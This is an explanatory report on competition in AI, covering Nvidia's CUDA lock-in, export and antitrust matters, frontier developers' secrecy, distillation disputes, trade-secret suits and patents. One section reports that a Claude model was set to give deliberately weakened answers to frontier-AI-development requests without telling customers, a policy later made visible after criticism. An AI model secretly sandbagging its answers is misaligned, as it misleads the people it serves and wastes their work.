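Nvidia first designed its chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), to draw images for video games, which takes thousands of small calculations at once. Training an AI model also consists largely of arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, lets programmers use the chips for this and other work besides graphics. They write kernels, short pieces of code that thousands of threads on the chip run at the same time, each on different data.

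Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which began at Facebook, or Google's JAX. When the model has to multiply two tables of numbers, the framework calls a routine from one of Nvidia's libraries, and Nvidia's driver passes the work to the chip. Switching to another company's chip affects each of these software layers differently.

| Layer | What it does | What a move requires |
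|---|---|---|
| AI framework | Lets researchers describe a model in mathematical operations | Little change, if the new chip's maker supports the framework |
| Custom kernels | Speed up operations that the standard routines handle slowly | Converting or rewriting the code, then tuning it again |
| Nvidia's libraries | Supply fast routines for common operations and for communication between chips | Equivalent libraries that are just as fast and reliable |
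| Compiler and driver | Turn code into the chip's own instructions | A different compiler and driver, because compiled CUDA programs will not run |
| Chip and links | Do the arithmetic and move the results | New chips and usually new connections between them |

A model written entirely in standard PyTorch operations is therefore fairly easy to move, but the libraries and custom kernels are harder to leave. Nvidia's terms for its AI products license the CUDA toolkit, the drivers and cuDNN, a library of routines for neural networks, only for systems with Nvidia hardware. The libraries also have uses outside AI. NVIDIA CUDA Wiki's *AIPS BOOM* lists some for physics simulation and for the light patterns that chip factories print on silicon. Nvidia keeps tuning the libraries to its latest hardware. According to the company, one common routine in the CUDA 13.4 release uses up to 92 per cent of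 the memory bandwidth of its Blackwell chips.

New techniques also tend to reach Nvidia's chips first. FlashAttention, a much faster way for a language model to relate words to one another, came out in 2022 as CUDA code, and owners of other chips had to wait for someone to convert it. In another sign of this tendency, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions of AI chips in research publications for the year, about 91 per cent of them referring to Nvidia's.

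### What the CUDA licence forbids

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, allows developers to use CUDA to write applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also prohibits reverse engineering, including taking apart the compiled programs that developers produce with CUDA's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform".

The clause seems aimed at translation layers, which convert a compiled CUDA application's instructions and requests so that it can run on another company's chip. OC3D's *Nvidia bans the use of translation layers on CUDA software* traces the wording to the online terms for CUDA 11.5. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found it in the licence files that came with version 11.6 and later. A software engineer known as Longhorn drew attention to it in 2024. The likely targets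 were ZLUDA, a translation layer that Intel and AMD had each been involved in, and some Chinese chip makers.

The ban is narrower than those headlines suggest. Developers own the applications they write, and the clause does not stop them from compiling their own source code with another company's compiler. The licence may not bind a rival that has never accepted it. In Europe, users' legal rights to study a program for compatibility could override part of the clause, although LzLabs lost to IBM after going well beyond those rights. No court appears to have ruled on Nvidia's wording, and until one does, the risk of a lawsuit may deter companies from paying for a translation layer.

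The licence also lets Nvidia change the software without notice and introduce incompatibilities between versions, though it generally keeps new versions compatible with old ones. Nvidia can end the licence of anyone who starts or joins legal proceedings against it over the software, so a company that depends on CUDA would risk losing access by suing.

### Links between chips

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers divide them among many. These chips constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia's proprietary connection, NVLink, joins 72 GPUs in a single rack, and an Nvidia library manages the traffic between them.

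A customer cannot replace one GPU in such a rack with one from AMD, whereas IBM's customers could replace a single disk drive and keep the rest of the system. In 2025 Nvidia began offering a version of NVLink to partners that design their own chips, but Nvidia decides who may use it and on what terms.

### When a move is worth the cost

Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the buyer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rival chip costs 25 per cent less than Nvidia's and has the same rated speed, but does 10 per cent less work in practice because its software is less mature. Work that costs $100 on Nvidia's chips then costs about $83 on the rival's ($75 ÷ 0.9). Converting the code takes 25 engineers a year and costs $10 million.

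A start-up that would spend $20 million on Nvidia chips saves $3.3 million by switching, but the $10 million conversion cost leaves it $6.7 million worse off. A cloud company that would spend $2 billion saves about $333 million, so the conversion cost hardly matters. A buyer that would spend $60 million breaks even.

Nvidia could eliminate the saving for both by cutting its price by a sixth. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the price of a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75 per cent, roughly 20 points above its closest competitor's. On those figures, Nvidia could afford the cut, which would still leave it a margin of 70 per cent.

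Buyers large enough to switch make up much of the market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

### AMD and the translation tools

AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, has built its own version of the software, ROCm, which follows CUDA closely, down to the names of functions. A program that reserves memory with "cudaMalloc" on an Nvidia chip uses "hipMalloc" on AMD's, and a conversion tool makes such changes automatically. AMD's edition of PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda", so many existing programs run without edits.

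Getting CUDA code to run on a rival's chip is easier than getting it to run fast. Nvidia's chips, for example, process threads in groups of 32, while AMD's main data-centre chips use groups of 64, so a kernel tuned for one can leave much of the other's capacity unused. Intel also has a converter. In 2021 it estimated from 70 benchmarks and samples that the tool could convert 90 to 95 per cent of CUDA code automatically, but the rest may include the parts that matter most for speed.

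AMD has made limited progress, although it advertises better hardware than Nvidia's and gives away software much like CUDA. Its quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $6.7 billion, Huxiu reported in August 2026, and it has multibillion-dollar agreements with several AI developers and cloud companies. But the consulting firm SemiAnalysis projected that AMD's share would double to only about 10 per cent by the middle of 2026, according to Storm.

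Translation layers are in a weaker position. They could make it easier for developers to run existing CUDA code on other GPUs (TechPowerUp, 2024), but their makers have to reproduce the behaviour of software that Nvidia can change in its next release. AMD also stopped funding one such layer, ZLUDA, in 2024, and its developer had to find another backer.

### Frameworks that hide the chip

For new programs, a better approach is to avoid CUDA code from the start. Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write a kernel once and compile it for Nvidia or AMD chips. PyTorch's compiler uses Triton to generate kernels automatically. JAX uses a different compiler, which can also compile programs for Google's chips.

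These tools move the dependence on Nvidia to a lower layer of software but do not always remove it. Every chip maker still has to write a compiler and libraries good enough to run models fast without manual tuning. Code optimized for one Nvidia generation also remains tied to that generation. AI coding tools that write and test kernels should reduce the cost of converting code for other chips, which would help small buyers most.

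### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google has gone furthest in doing without Nvidia. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with the chip company Broadcom, and writes the compilers and frameworks for them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) rates the TPU as the most mature custom AI chip among the large cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and TPUs supply around three-quarters of Google's share. Google's TPUs therefore make up almost a fifth of the total.

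Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips from 2022.

Until 2026, Google kept most of its TPUs for itself and rented out the rest through its own cloud. That October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to the chips. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports a forecast that would put Google's output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments.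 These are plans and projections, though, and a developer that buys TPUs replaces some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Google.

Amazon has its own chip, Trainium, and software to connect it to PyTorch and JAX. It runs large data centres full of Trainium chips, but outsiders know less about the numbers. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told investors in September that Google sold twice as many AI chips as its nearest cloud rival. Kurian was promoting his own product, but no large cloud company has publicly come close to Google's scale.

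### Shared standards for links

AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft and others have drawn up an open alternative to NVLink called UALink. The first version, published in April 2025, can connect up to 1,024 chips. If several companies build chips and switches to this standard, a buyer could mix suppliers, but each company still has to design, manufacture and test its hardware.

Ethernet is already an open standard for connecting racks, and Nvidia's competitors are ahead in at least one respect. Broadcom began volume production of a 102.4-terabit-per-second switch chip in March 2026, while Tom's Hardware did not expect Nvidia's competing product in volume until the second half of the year.

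### How much of the lead comes from software

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary widely. Huxiu puts its share of the AI accelerator market at about 90 per cent, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. The lower figure probably includes chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use rather than for sale. Measures of computing power are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on each chip's rated speed, and most of its estimates have an error range spanning a factor of about two.

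Nvidia's supporters argue that it leads because its products are better, and there is good evidence for this. It redesigns its chips almost every year, sells networking and cooling with them, and has secured large amounts of capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Google and Amazon still spend heavily on Nvidia chips despite having their own. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance is spreading to inference, the running of finished models. A finished model is usually easier to move to other chips than a training program, so if CUDA were the main reason for Nvidia's lead, the company would probably be losing ground in inference.

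Limited supply complicates the comparison. Demand for AI chips still exceeds production, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so sales partly reflect which companies reserved manufacturing capacity. A cloud company may buy TPUs because it cannot get enough GPUs, or Nvidia GPUs because AMD cannot deliver.

China offers a partial test of CUDA's hold on buyers, because American export rules and Chinese policy have restricted Nvidia's sales there. Domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most capable models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some analysts expect the domestic share to reach 90 per cent. CUDA does not prevent a switch when buyers have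 little choice. But the continued use of Nvidia for training may be due as much to the limits of Chinese chip factories as to software.

Nobody has separated these causes well enough to put a percentage on CUDA's contribution. The best clue may be that Nvidia has 91 per cent of chip mentions in research but only three-fifths of computing power. University groups and small companies, which cannot write their own compilers, stay with Nvidia much more than Google does. The gap between the two figures exaggerates this difference, because the largest developers publish little about their hardware. Even so, CUDA probably explains a large part of Nvidia's hold on small and medium-sized buyers and much less of its sales to the biggest.

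### The French case

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority later opened a separate case on the company. In mid-2024 the authority published a market study that warned of the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. The study made no finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

On 9 July 2026 the authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority had announced no decision by 4 December. That day it co-hosted a G7 competition summit on the inputs that AI needs (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

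### The American inquiries

The US Justice Department began examining Nvidia's conduct under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured customers. Bao's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report, says officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such an arrangement would resemble IBM's old practice of tying its punched cards to its machines. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing for smaller cloud companies that buy its chips could also lead to a lawsuit. The department has not publicly accused Nvidia of any of this.

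Groq designs chips for running AI models quickly. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal worth about $20 billion, but did not buy the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and is examining whether it chose this structure to avoid a merger review.

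Nvidia can point out that Groq still exists and that the licence is not exclusive. Antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, so the department may find it hard to treat the deal as a merger. But another company that licensed the same technology would not get the engineers who went to Nvidia. American licensees of the German chemical patents had a similar problem. If the department finds wrongdoing, it could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

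In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that CNBC separately confirmed that an inquiry exists.

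Nvidia could gain from owning the site without blocking anyone. Developers often run whichever version of a model is easiest to download, so Nvidia could make the versions tuned for CUDA more prominent. The company says Hugging Face will continue to work with other chip and cloud providers. It made a similar promise about SchedMD, a maker of open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers that it bought in 2025. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. Before then, the department could seek a consent decree that makes the Hugging Face promise binding.

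## Frontier AI developers: secret methods and restricted access

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, protect their lead mainly by keeping their methods secret and by deciding who may use their models and for what. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chips alone rarely keep one of them ahead, because Nvidia sells the same chips to competing AI companies.

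Frontier AI developers can sell access to a model without handing it over. A customer's request goes over the internet to the developer's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. A rival therefore cannot inspect the model itself, whereas Telex could take apart an IBM disk drive to see how it connected.

### What developers keep secret

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A rival with a copy and enough chips could run the model immediately. Training methods would take a rival longer to use, but they stay useful longer because they also help with the next model. They include how to select and mix the data, how to set up the training run and what to do when it goes wrong. Developers also keep much of their training data secret, including examples written by paid experts or generated with other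 models.

Developers also keep some models secret. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, describes charts Anthropic published in December 2026 that show three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

Frontier AI developers can benefit from a model without releasing it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that they use internal models to produce training data for the models they sell. Lambert thinks this helps explain why a mid-sized Claude model, Sonnet, was for a time better than the larger Opus model Anthropic was selling.

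Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

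### Why methods matter

Better methods let a developer get the same result from fewer chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a developer with the latest methods can train a model for $100 million, a competitor whose methods are a year old would need about $600 million, and one two years behind would need about $3.6 billion. The estimate covers the whole field, including published improvements, so only part of that advantage depends on secrets.

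Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 support the same view. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that outsiders had overestimated the computing power used to train its models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it did not have access to their figures.

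Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more detailed numbers on the same day. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its prediction error as "loss". In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

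Anthropic built the index and did not test every model under the same settings, so the smaller differences may mean little. But the larger ones suggest that a developer can gain a great deal in the second stage without a better base model. The general idea of reinforcement learning is public, but developers usually don't publish which tasks they use or how they score them. BASF's ammonia patents similarly gave the pressures but not the catalyst.

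### From publication to secrecy

AI companies used to publish much more of their research. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Anyone could build on the published design, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models.

OpenAI began restricting access to its models in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the weights that November. In 2020 it published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size and the sources of its data, but it sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights.

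OpenAI also stopped describing its methods when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In September 2024 the company released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a summary of that reasoning, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest. Google at first showed the reasoning of its Gemini models but later hid it too, which Lambert attributes to fear that rivals would train on it.

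Safety concerns and competition both give developers a reason for this secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. OpenAI cited both when explaining its secrecy about GPT-4.

OpenAI and Anthropic became slightly more open in late 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use such measurements to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that developers rarely share this kind of data. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that disclosing the computing figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject important enough to justify it. Both companies revealed how far their models had improved, which gives a rival little help in matching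 them.

### Terms of service that bar competitors

Customers must accept a developer's terms to use its frontier models. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

Read literally, both clauses prohibit more than copying a model's answers. They also bar a rival developer from using code the model writes to build its own training software, because that code is output too. But the companies have rarely enforced the terms against small developers. Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models worried about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded in 2024 and no company took action against them.

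Larger companies have lost access. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access starting in July. A year later Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was then reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The acquisition later fell through.

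In August 2025, Wired reported, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in breach of its terms, but promised to keep allowing access for safety tests and comparisons between models. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was normal in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. The next month Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese firms.

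The companies could keep working after these refusals, since Windsurf could offer its users other models and OpenAI had its own. By contrast, a ship that Marconi's stations refused to serve often had no other station within range.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had at first considered models of this class too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding software flaws. In a 319-page document accompanying the release, Anthropic disclosed another restriction. If a customer asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the customer.

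Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the passage. Anthropic explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and that it did not want to help the people most willing to break its terms. It could weaken an answer by changing the customer's request or by adjusting the model. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than one in a thousand organisations.

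Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would increase its lead.

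Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5 would now pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the customer each time. The company said it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, and because doing so let it target them more narrowly and release the model sooner.

The change matters commercially because a customer who knows about a refusal can go to another supplier, while one who receives a secretly weakened answer may waste weeks on it. Anthropic still restricts the same work but no longer hides the restriction. Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction.

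### How distillation works

A rival can learn much from a model's answers without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In its original, more precise sense, distillation means training one language model to match the probabilities another gives to every candidate for its next word, perhaps 70 per cent for one word and 20 per cent for another. These probabilities contain far more information than the chosen word alone. Lambert explains that outsiders cannot use this method with a commercial model because the developer does not reveal enough of the probabilities. They have to use the finished text instead, which is most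 useful when it includes the model's reasoning.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected output from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, a journal on national security law.

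The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on what Claude did best, such as writing code and using other software to complete a task. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. Later in 2026 Anthropic made a similar allegation against Alibaba, the Chinese group behind the Qwen models.

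In material published with its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's earlier accusation by denying that it had deliberately trained on text from OpenAI's models. It said that the web pages it had collected contained some answers from those models, so its model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, because people often post such answers online. But it does not address Anthropic's claim, which concerns accounts opened to collect its models' answers.

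Other critics call the complaint hypocritical. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, responded in February that Anthropic had itself taken training data on a massive scale. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. A judge had earlier ruled that training on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

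The criticism of the ban itself is fair. Frontier developers trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and now forbid others to train on their models' output. Their legal claim to that output may be weaker than an author's claim to a text, because American copyright does not protect work without a human author. They therefore depend on contracts, which do not bind someone who finds a model's answer on a website. The criticism applies less to the complaint about fraudulent accounts, since a company that opens one has accepted the terms under a false name.

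### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends in significant part on what they took from American models. It concludes that this progress therefore does not prove that American limits on chip exports have failed.

Lambert accepts that distillation helps but does not think it is crucial. He calls DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. For the other two, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, which gives roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens that Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used for a comparable stage of training. The same assumption gives DeepSeek only about 1.5 billion to 4 billion.

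Having a stronger model's answers is not enough, however. Lambert notes that training on them sometimes makes the weaker model worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do, because a model has to generate and learn from its own attempts, and a developer cannot replace those with answers from Claude. This process takes most of the computing power at that stage.

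Distillation may be most valuable as a substitute for chips. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay to use another company's model to produce and clean up its training data. Distillation would then matter more to Chinese developers than to equally skilled American ones.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls and wants to protect its product, while Lambert works on open models and has long trained on other models' output. Neither has shown how well the Chinese models would have done without Claude.

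### The defences of October 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 per cent less data because of new defences. Anthropic also accused another Chinese developer, Zhipu, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of American models.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the quantity of reasoning text taken was 10 to 100 times lower. That figure covers only reasoning text, and distillers could still train on Claude's final answers. Anthropic can also count only the activity it detects, so it would miss anyone who had found another way in.

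A 90 per cent cut and a 99 per cent cut are very different in practice. If applied to February's 16 million exchanges, for example, the first would leave 1.6 million and the second 160,000, about as many as DeepSeek's whole campaign. By Lambert's reckoning, 160,000 would be too few to matter much.

Such defences can also block honest customers. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. In February, Lambert doubted that any developer could fully stop distillation while selling access to its best models. The October figures, if they hold, suggest that a developer can at least make the most useful part of a model's output harder to obtain.

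### What a trade-secret suit must prove

Frontier developers also lose secrets when employees leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that AI companies are suing competitors and former staff more often because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI technology poorly.

Such suits are hard to win. The company must identify particular information that qualifies as a trade secret and show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. A new employer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from a breach of duty, and hiring someone who knows secrets does not prove this.

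Secrecy across the AI industry also makes copying harder to prove. A developer that suspects a rival of copying its training method can see only the rival's finished model, which may perform equally well for quite different reasons, whereas someone who suspects a rival of copying a machine can buy one and look inside.

In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get secrets about xAI's Grok models and data centres. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in June 2026 without allowing xAI to amend its complaint again. The reason, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, was that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees. The case ended before trial, so the court did not decide whether individual employees had taken anything.

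### Why staff can move so easily

California law makes the problem worse for employers. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor after leaving. Its courts have also refused to keep former employees out of similar jobs on the ground that the new work would inevitably reveal the old employer's secrets. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately. The engineer may not take files or disclose secrets, but may use general skill and experience, which a court would struggle to separate from the memory of which experiments failed.

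Employees often move between the companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Employers elsewhere have more control over such moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. That is a long time in this field, because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls to a sixth within a year.

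Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, tests how far an employer can go without a non-compete agreement. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, of taking trade secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and led design work on the iPhone and Apple Watch. All three defendants deny the allegations.

OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on 27 November. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that Apple rehired an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI and had taken documents about a new device and plans for future ones. OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with it, and of encouraging staff to use their personal devices and accounts for work, then keeping access to these after they leave. It says that 400 people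 have left Apple for OpenAI and that Apple wants to frighten others into staying. Apple denies using the rehired employee to get confidential information and calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

The dispute concerns devices rather than AI models, and neither side has proved its claims. But a lawsuit can discourage people from changing jobs even if it fails, since few engineers want a former employer's lawyers to search their messages. Lawsuits could therefore give a large company some of the protection it would get from noncompete agreements, which California does not enforce against employees.

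### How well secrecy holds

The progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough test of how well secrecy protects a frontier developer's lead. Secrecy has not stopped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which release models this way, from following closely behind. Anthropic wrote in October that distillation had helped overseas developers keep pace with American companies. Lambert gives more credit to the Chinese developers' own work, and judges from their published research that they are very good at reinforcement learning.

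BASF's secrets held up American ammonia makers for years. A secret method in AI probably loses its value faster, because other developers keep finding better methods. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate, a developer whose methods were three months behind the leader's would need only about 1.6 times as much computing power to match it (6^0.25), and one six months behind would need about 2.4 times as much (6^0.5).

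Public test scores probably understate the leaders' advantage because they leave out unreleased models, such as the one Anthropic had in November. Lambert also thinks that Chinese developers' approach to the standard tests makes them look a little closer to the leaders than they are. A rival that matches a leader's score has not necessarily learned the leader's methods. It may have found others that work as well, in which case the leader's secrets can lose their value without being discovered.

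Anthropic's new defences may help settle the argument about distillation. If they work, and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 while their developers' chip supply stays the same, distillation probably mattered more than Lambert thinks.

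## AI patents and shared protocols

Companies are applying for AI patents faster than ever, but no frontier developer appears to have used one to keep a rival off the market, the way Xerox did with copiers. Most patent suits against these developers come from patent owners that sell no competing AI model.

### Who owns AI patents

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, tracks patents on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts patent families, each of which contains all the filings for one invention. The number published each year rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China produced more than 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025. The annual American total rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. Japan's rose from 398 to 3,835,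 mostly because of one company, SoftBank.

| Owner | Country | Families, 2014–2025 | Of these, published in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | 2,985 | 2,978 |
| Tencent | China | 2,702 | 628 |
| Ping An | China | 2,240 | 676 |
| Baidu | China | 1,902 | 668 |
| Alphabet (Google) | United States | 1,083 | 640 |
| Microsoft | United States | 865 | 488 |
| IBM | United States | 821 | 220 |
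| Nvidia | United States | 497 | 333 |

These totals are a poor measure of who could block whom, partly because they include applications that no patent office has yet approved. Only about 9 per cent of the 2025 patent families had been published in more than one country, so few could yet block a rival abroad.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic patent

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI* (2024). By 2024 the company was asking for unusually fast approval of its patent applications, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024).

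OpenAI's patent holdings are still small. WIPO counted 35 filings in late 2025. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent-services firm PatentVest, found 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired the rest when it bought two start-ups. Because OpenAI often files the same invention in several ways, PatentVest thinks the 69 families cover only about 35 inventions. Anthropic owned about 17 families and had filed only about one of them itself.

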